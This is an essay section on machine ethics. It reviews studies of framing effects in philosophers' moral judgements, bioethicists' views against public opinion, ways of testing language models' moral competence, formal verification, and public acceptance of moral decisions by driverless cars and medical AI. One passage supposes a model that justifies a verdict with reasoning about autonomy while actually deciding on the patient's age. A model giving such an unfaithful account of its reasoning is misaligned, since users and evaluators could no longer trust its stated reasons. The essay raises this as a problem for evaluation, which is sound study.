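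One way to test experts' judgement is to change something that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, changed the order in which people read pairs of moral cases, and found that the order influenced philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports an experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker in front of it. Of those who read the diversion case first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read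 the pushing case first. The order of the cases affected philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as it affected the other participants.

The wording of options had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, and chose between saving some for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of how many would die.

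Schwitzgebel and Cushman had given the philosophers a good chance to avoid these effects. The cases were famous, and half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and think about other ways to describe the case. Those participants took much longer to respond, but order and wording affected them just as much. However, the order of the trolley cases did not have the expected effect this time on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, 62% had accepted the doctrine after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%.

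The philosophers might have been responding to a real difference in meaning. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, which would make the gamble more attractive in the second wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read. Instead, the answers moved closer to an even split.

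Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it towards a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement that he should do this depended significantly on whether the statement ended with the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' agreement did not. But the philosophers were still susceptible to the disaster wording, and their advantage across all five scenarios was not statistically significant. Wiegmann accepts that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he would bet on it replicating.

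These experiments are a reason not to accept ethicists' verdicts on unusual dilemmas without checking them. They show much less about a nurse's judgement of a familiar kind of refusal, because none of the cases came from the participants' daily work. But other professionals may also be susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an experiment on the disaster scenario in which the wording influenced intelligence analysts more than it influenced students. A team that collects expert verdicts could screen out those that depend on wording or order, much as Savulescu and colleagues screen the public's preferences.

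Simana raises the more general doubt that moral experts may judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, as people usually do according to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory. She admits that nobody has tested the theory as a whole, and that some people can reason their way to conclusions against their intuitions. A reason found afterwards can also be a good one. If a doctor feels at once that forcing an antibiotic on the woman with pneumonia would be wrong, and only later thinks of her autonomy, her autonomy can still justify the verdict. But an expert who can justify any first reaction will not catch many of their own mistakes. Simana recommends exposing experts to people with other backgrounds, whose intuitions may differ.

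### In defence of moral expertise

Peter Singer and Deane Wells defended moral expertise by pointing to what philosophers know and have time to do. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) summarise Singer and Wells's conditions as an understanding of moral concepts and theories, skill in argument, and good information about the question. G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu list six things that make a moral judge reliable: logical competence, understanding of concepts, knowledge of relevant facts, openness to revision, empathy and avoidance of bias.

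On this account, the experiments show that philosophers are weak on only one item of the list. They may well be strong on logic. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did unusually well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy students evaluated arguments better than other groups did. Philosophers also have no special authority on the ward under this list, since an experienced nurse may know more of the relevant facts and better understand what a patient is going through.

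Bina and colleagues describe another kind of moral expert, who consistently acts well but may be unable to explain why. They argue that neither kind of expertise reduces to the other. This supports asking both kinds of expert about a system, but for different things. A nurse who reliably treats frightened patients well is a good source of verdicts about how to treat them, while an ethicist is a better source of objections to those verdicts, especially since skilled practitioners can pass on the outdated ideals of their culture.

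Philosophers mostly believe in moral expertise, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. According to Bina and colleagues, a survey of more than four thousand philosophers found that almost 50% thought philosophers had both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right, while almost 40% thought they had only better analytical skills.

### Bioethicists and the public

If bioethicists are experts, the public may often be wrong about medical ethics. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues surveyed 824 American bioethicists for *Bioethicists Today* (2024) and found important differences between their views and the US public's. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, reports that most of the bioethicists oppose paying people for organs, while half the public supports it. The public would also give younger patients priority for ventilators and vaccines,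 whereas bioethicists generally favour preventing death regardless of age. Gregg says both groups are about evenly split on whether clinicians may help patients end their lives, so a system has no consensus to match on that question.

According to Gregg, Pierson and colleagues think the gap is harmful, partly because bioethicists are not the only people who can be right. He replies that we should expect a gap because bioethicists have training in ethics, rely on evidence, practise balancing competing values, and can be more objective than the public. His point about evidence is fair where the public has the facts wrong, but his claim about objectivity needs more support, given how easily wording influenced the philosophers. He accepts that experts can learn from the public, particularly about experiences the experts don't share.

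The survey also found that bioethicists' general ethical commitments predict their views on particular issues. This matters more for system design than the gap between bioethicists and the public. People's preferred theories made no clear difference to how they judged drivers in the Agent-Deed-Consequence experiments, but they apparently do make a difference in bioethics, so the choice of panel partly determines its verdicts. A system that matched a panel of mostly consequentialists might agree poorly with a panel of mostly deontologists. Its developers would have adopted the first panel's mix of general theories without deliberately choosing it.

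The respondents may also be the wrong experts for a system like METHAD, which imitates hospital ethics committees. In a commentary published alongside Gregg's, Bernard Lo notes that only 1,749 people were eligible for the survey, while American hospitals have about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants. He thinks that, because of this selection, the survey probably underestimates how common some views are, such as strong opposition to abortion. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) say in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* that another survey confirms some of the results, but this doesn't show what the excluded consultants think.

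### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even if the experts are right, a system can match their verdicts for bad reasons. Suppose a program recommends accepting the refusal of the woman with pneumonia. It may have learned that competent patients can refuse treatment, or it may have learned that treating people over seventy isn't worth the cost. If most refusals in the test cases come from old people, both rules will score well. But they lead to different recommendations when a competent thirty-year-old refuses the same drug. Testers could expose the bad rule by changing only the patient's age, but they would have to think of doing so.

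Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. They counted how many papers used each kind of test:

| What the papers tested or asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| Match between verdicts and a reference standard | 52 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
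| Whether verdicts fall within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model knows it needs more information | 3 |

No paper investigated whether a model's stated justification was the real basis for its verdict. A model could recommend accepting a patient's refusal because of the patient's age, then justify the recommendation with an excellent paragraph about autonomy. That paragraph would score highly on PrinciplismQA, which gives marks for the considerations an answer covers, and on tests that ask people which of two moral explanations seems better. Snoswell and colleagues report that people have sometimes rated language models' moral reasoning at least as highly as humans', but these ratings measure how convincing the reasoning is.

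They also object that almost every test gives the model a neat summary in which the morally important facts stand out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. If a test question mentions that the woman's son will inherit her house, the model has a strong hint that he may be pressuring her. In a real hospital record, the only sign might be a nurse's note that he answers for her, and a model that does well on the summary might overlook it.

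Snoswell and colleagues think that, outside extreme cases, moral questions rarely have a single correct answer to score a system against. They would instead ask whether the system is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes.

This would improve the test with the two ethicists. Researchers could require the program to give the shared answer in the 80 agreed cases, and in the 20 disputed cases grade only its reasons and consistency. Consistency here includes treating morally similar patients alike, which the language models that gave the same answer to one case ten times might still fail to do.

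But somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and experts are the obvious candidates. Snoswell and colleagues also suggest dividing moral reasoning into steps and comparing a model with human experts at each one. This comparison would catch the program that uses age as its reason, but it still relies on the experts' standards. A doctor in 1950 who hid every cancer diagnosis to spare patients distress would have been consistent, and most colleagues would have found the reason adequate. Grading reasons lets outsiders see the basis for a verdict, which makes such a mistake easier to criticise but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it.

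### What a formal proof adds

Some developers offer a formal proof that a system obeys its rules. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tries, a proof can cover every case that a mathematical model of the system allows. One common method, model checking, uses software to examine every state the modelled system can reach and look for one that breaks a rule. If the software finds one, it reports the steps that led there.

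Suppose a hospital forbids its program to recommend any treatment that a patient recorded as competent has refused. A proof could establish that the program obeys this rule whatever the patient's age, diagnosis or chance of recovery. Such a proof would rule out the program that overrides the thirty-year-old, even if nobody had thought of her case. For this one rule, the proof would be much better evidence about new cases than a high test score.

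The proof would not show that the record is correct. If a doctor had wrongly recorded a confused patient as competent, the program would follow the rule and still give bad advice. The proof also would not show that the rule is right. A hospital in 1950 could have had an equally good proof that its program followed a rule never to reveal a cancer diagnosis.

Developers could combine the two kinds of evidence by asking experts to approve the rules and then proving that the system follows them. Experts could still approve a rule without foreseeing what it implies. The home-care robot's original rule about calling for help probably looked respectful until the checking software showed that the robot would abandon an unconscious user. The software can therefore also supply cases for experts to judge, including some they might not think of themselves.

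How much a proof can cover depends on the system. GenEth's rules are short enough to check directly. METHAD's network is small, so someone could probably search its possible inputs for a competent refusal that it would override. For a general-purpose language model, even stating the rule is difficult, because a patient's refusal and the evidence of competence are given as ordinary text. A proof would need an exact definition of which texts describe a competent refusal, and ethicists would probably disagree about some texts.

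## What makes users accept a system's moral decisions

A hospital could install a program that provably follows rules its ethicists approve, and then find that nobody uses it. Tolmeijer and colleagues had a similar worry about machines that follow only one ethical theory. Acceptance can mean approving of a decision, trusting the system that made it, intending to use the system or actually using it, and studies often merge these.

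The four outcomes do not always occur together. A commuter might distrust driverless taxis but take one because no other taxi is free. A nurse might approve of a program's advice about one patient's refusal of treatment but not trust it to advise on the next.

People also differ in how much choice they have about using these systems. Passengers can decide whether to buy or ride in a driverless car, but a cyclist beside it can only put up with it or complain. Clinicians can usually ignore a program's advice, while a patient may never learn that the doctor consulted one.

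### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in a journal in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, which are the best-known evidence that people can approve of a car's moral decisions without being willing to buy the car. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

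The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding in the car with someone else, such as a relative. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. But when they imagined a family member dying with them, their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without government regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths.

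Bonnefon and his colleagues describe a social dilemma in which everyone benefits if other people's cars minimise deaths, but each person would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. Regulation is a common solution to such dilemmas, but here it might cause deaths by putting people off a safer kind of car.

The differences are large, but participants had just imagined their own deaths and were answering questions about a purchase that none of them could make in 2015. An actual buyer would probably think more about the price and the overall risk of a crash. A later commentary, also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the scenarios gave only partial information and suggests asking people about other people's purchases as well as their own. The fourth of the original surveys came close to this by having 267 people divide 100 points between several algorithms.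 The algorithm that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars and 33 as a choice for participants' own.

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found a smaller gap. They asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan to choose between cars that always save the most people, always save their occupants, always save pedestrians or choose at random:

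| Question | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular setting for all cars | Save the most (55.3%) | Save pedestrians (54.6%) |
| Would choose that setting for their own car | 45.7% | 56.9% |
| Would choose to save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Would choose to save occupants if a young relative were often a passenger | 57% | 40.2% |
| Would choose to save pedestrians if a young relative were often a pedestrian | 50% | 74.3% |

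Participants mostly wanted to buy cars that behaved as they thought all cars should, until they thought about their families. Most of the Japanese participants preferred to buy a car that would put pedestrians' lives before their own. This suggests that the gap Bonnefon's team found depends partly on the country and on whom people imagine in danger. Takaguchi and colleagues admit that their wording may also have encouraged socially desirable answers. They cite Liu and Liu's (2021) survey of 580 people in China, in which participants were willing to pay more for a car that saved its occupants.

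All of these studies measure approval or intention, but Waymo's driverless taxis offer some evidence about actual use. Many people evidently ride in them without knowing how the software would trade their safety against a cyclist's. That doesn't show they would approve of the trade-off, and paying for one trip is a much smaller commitment than buying a car.

### Whether people want a machine to decide

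Users may also object to a machine making moral decisions, whatever it decides. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this with online participants from the United States and Canada. In the driving study, 242 participants read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The difference was 1.60 times the typical spread of the answers, a measure called Cohen's d, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

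In one medical scenario, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. When the boy died, participants rated the computer's role as less acceptable than the doctor's (d = 0.79). The difference was still 0.62 in a separate study in which he recovered, so the aversion isn't just a fear that machines will decide badly. Participants also thought the computer was less able to think and feel than the doctor, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in their ratings.

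The larger effect in driving doesn't show that people object to machines more on the road than in hospital. The driving study didn't describe any particular decision or outcome, and almost anyone might prefer the familiar arrangement when told nothing else. Participants in the medical study were also members of the public judging a stranger's case, and real patients or surgeons might answer differently.

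The aversion has lasted in driving. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments in China, with 254 and 269 participants. Each participant judged either a human driver or an AI that made either a utilitarian or a deontological choice in a crash. In both experiments, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human and generally preferred the utilitarian choice. More than half of the participants in the first experiment said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles. Some may have been thinking of driver assistance, but if the figure is roughly right, unfamiliarity can't fully explain the aversion.

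Some of the vehicle experts Milford and colleagues interviewed share this feeling. One argued that a machine using only logic would need "the whole knowledge of the universe" to decide perfectly. Human drivers don't meet that standard either, so a machine's failure to meet it is a poor reason to prefer them.

There may be exceptions in medicine. The Psychology of Technology Institute's 2020 blog post *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses a paper by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. The finding may not be reliable, according to the post. If it is, people may object less to a machine that protects a patient's accepted right than to one that decides what is best for them.

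### Advice, expertise and agreed rules

Bigman and Gray also looked for ways to reduce the aversion, asking 100 people to choose who should decide about the boy's operation. Only four chose the computer alone, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. The result is encouraging for systems like METHAD, which only advise, although a third of participants did not want even advice from a computer. A car cannot take an advisory role when it has to brake within a second.

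Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions didn't make it significantly more acceptable. A higher success rate helped, but only when people could compare it directly with the doctor's. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer. In another experiment, in which each participant read about only the computer or only the doctor, raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference.

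Patients rarely see two success rates side by side, so the second result is probably closer to what would happen in a hospital. "Expertise" here also meant making decisions that turn out well, which is evidence of technical skill but not of whether doctors or nurses would endorse the computer's moral priorities.

The evidence on agreed norms is closer to that question, although it comes from business. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from making sure people follow existing rules. In one experiment, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Some read that the company had committed to external standards and needed someone to apply them consistently. Others read that it had no such standards yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then rated on a slider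 whether a human (0) or an AI (100) would produce more ethical outcomes in the role.

Average preference for the AI was 46.9 for applying existing standards and 34.5 for defining them (d = 0.34). The difference is modest, and people who read about applying standards still didn't prefer the AI on average. In that group, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who read about defining standards. People in the defining group more often said that moral decisions need a human.

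Nyilasy and colleagues found a small preference for AI in their other experiments, in which each participant read about only one overseer. In one, 601 people read about a company that used either an AI or a human to check that it made its shoes ethically. They were more willing to buy the shoes if the overseer was an AI, averaging 4.85 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale. The gap was about the same when participants read that the overseer had previously put profit before ethics.

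If this carries over to hospitals, patients might be more comfortable with a program that applies an agreed rule about competent patients refusing treatment than with one that weighs principles separately for each patient. But even if the program has no selfish motives, the hospital could choose rules that save it money, and patients who suspected this would have little reason to find the program's consistency reassuring.

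### Does expert ethics raise acceptance?

None of these experiments directly tests whether users accept a system more readily because it follows ethics that experts recognise. Nyilasy's team varied whether standards existed but not who wrote them. Developers of ethical systems tend to present the link as a hope. Cecchini and colleagues, for example, write that building ethical settings into vehicles "may foster public trust".

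Some evidence suggests that users dislike machines that follow a single moral theory. In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025, described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*) found that people distrust moral advisers who reason in a utilitarian way and expect artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. A purely utilitarian program for hospitals might therefore lose users' trust, even though people often approve of utilitarian choices by cars. These findings don't show that adding the norms of medicine would restore that trust, or that a purely deontological program would have the same problem.

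There is also some evidence about systems that match the user's own values. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reports an experiment in which participants (34, judging by the statistics) first made their own choice in a crash dilemma and then rated an AI's choice. They found the AI far more acceptable when it had chosen as they did (d = 3.28). An effect that large isn't surprising, since people who have just made a choice presumably think it was a good one. The experiment measured approval of single decisions, and people might still prefer to ride in a car that follows a public standard.

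If doctors who use clinical decision support also approve mainly of advice that matches what they already think, they will ignore the program when it could have corrected them. Their satisfaction with it would also be a bad measure of its value.

A proper test of the claim would measure the effect of the endorsement by giving all participants the same decisions and varying only the stated source, such as a panel of nurses, a survey of patients or a moral theory. A second experiment could keep the stated source the same and vary the decisions, to find out whether users prefer what experts actually recommend. Researchers could run both with real patients and clinicians, and later check whether the clinicians kept using the system.

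### High ratings for a language model's advice

People who say they don't want machines making moral decisions can still like a machine's moral advice when they read it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with ordinary people and with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

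*OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, The Decoder's article on the preprint, reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah and from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's explanations also did slightly better than those of ordinary people.

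An earlier study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had a similar result. As The Psychologist reports, 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations and tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. However, according to a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, the human evaluations came from university students, and the AI's apparent moral superiority was due to its style. Appiah is a far better writer than most students, so he is a more demanding comparison, but a newspaper column also has to entertain. Readers might prefer a careful, sympathetic answer to a witty one without judging its moral content to be any better.

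Even if style made no difference, high ratings wouldn't show that the advice was sound. Suppose the son of the woman with pneumonia asks whether he should keep urging her to take the antibiotic. One adviser tells him that he is a loving son and should never give up on her. Another tells him that she has decided, and that he should consider whether his own wishes are adding to the pressure on her. The son would probably prefer the first answer, and most raters might too, although the second is better advice. Ratings are evidence of soundness only if the raters can recognise good moral advice, and experts are supposed to be better at recognising it.

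*Discerning What Matters* (2025) draws a related analogy with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. People who share the mistake would mark its answers as correct. We can check their ratings by doing the calculation, but we can check moral ratings only through further argument and other people's judgement.

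Another reason to be cautious about such tests is that the questions sent to "The Ethicist" are so hard, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American. When reasonable people disagree about the answer, a high average rating may only mean that the advice offended few of them.

The ratings show that people may be quite willing to follow a language model's moral advice. This makes the unsound advice more worrying, because users are less likely to question it.

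### Letting users choose the settings

Users sometimes want a system that is harder to defend. In the British sample, 57% of people who imagined a young relative as a frequent passenger wanted a car that would always save its occupants. Taken literally, "always" means the car would kill ten pedestrians to save one passenger. Takaguchi and colleagues read rule 9 of the German ethics code as forbidding cars to sacrifice pedestrians for their occupants. A manufacturer could refuse to sell such a car and perhaps lose the customer, or let owners choose their own ethical setting.

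Takaguchi and colleagues favour giving users some choice of settings, mainly because it could save lives overall. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and driverless cars cause a tenth as many for the same amount of driving. If people can choose their settings and 70% of driving becomes driverless, there are 300 + 70 = 370 deaths. If a compulsory setting reduces the driverless share to 50%, there are 500 + 50 = 550. Choice would then save 180 lives, and selfish settings would cancel that out only if they more than tripled the deaths that driverless cars cause. But if the compulsory setting reduced the driverless share only to 68%, choice would save just 18 lives, and selfish settings could easily cancel that out.

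The argument therefore depends on how many buyers a compulsory setting would put off, and the survey measures this badly. Participants first said how likely they were to buy a driverless car in general. Later they answered the same question for a world in which every car had to save the most people, and their average likelihood fell from 5.13 to 4.14 out of 7 in Britain and from 5.66 to 4.17 in Japan. Between the two questions, they read about the different ways a car might choose who dies, which alone could have made them less keen. Nobody asked how likely they would be to buy a car whose setting they could choose.

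Another of the survey's results gives better support. About 77% of British participants and 79% of Japanese participants would probably buy a car under at least one of the three compulsory settings, close to the 74% and 82% who initially said they would probably buy one. This suggests that offering all three settings would lose few buyers. However, someone might buy a car that minimises deaths if everyone else must have one too, but change their mind if others can buy cars that protect only their occupants.

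Takaguchi and colleagues also appeal to autonomy, particularly when the owner's own life is at stake. This is a good argument for letting people choose to take more risk themselves, for example by choosing a car that will hit a wall to avoid a pedestrian. It is much weaker for a car that always saves its occupants, because the pedestrian hasn't agreed to the owner's choice. Parents have special duties to their children, and may spend more on a safer seat for their own child than for a stranger's, but the seat doesn't endanger another child. Defenders of choice could reply that parents already buy large, heavy cars, which are more dangerous to the people they hit, and that the law allows this. This shows that we tolerate shifting some risk to strangers, but it doesn't justify shifting it without limit.

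Letting owners choose their car's setting also raises problems for them. Takaguchi and colleagues note that an owner who picks a selfish setting might be morally responsible for a pedestrian's death, and perhaps liable for damages, much like a driver who speeds. Insurers might charge more for such settings, and neighbours might disapprove of them. However, the researchers think people should take moral responsibility for how they use AI, which a compulsory setting makes harder.

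One alternative they mention is to allow choice at first and require cars to save the most people once driverless cars have replaced most human drivers. Until then, pedestrians would bear the extra risk, and owners who had paid for protection would probably resist the change. Subsidies look fairer because they would raise uptake at taxpayers' expense instead of putting the people whom the cars might hit at greater risk. The researchers estimate, from the prices at which participants would switch between cars, that about £4,000 per car might persuade Japanese buyers to accept one that saves the most people. A regulator could also limit the risk a car may impose on others and let owners choose freely within that limit, though it is unclear how many of the 57% would still buy the car.

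In medicine, the person choosing the setting is often the one who bears the consequences. Respect for autonomy supports letting patients set METHAD's slider between a longer life and a better one. It also counts against giving doctors or relatives a slider for how much the patient's wishes matter, or letting a medic decide how far a triage model should favour the deserving. With such a slider, a doctor who wanted to treat the woman with pneumonia against her will could lower the weight of autonomy until the program recommended it.
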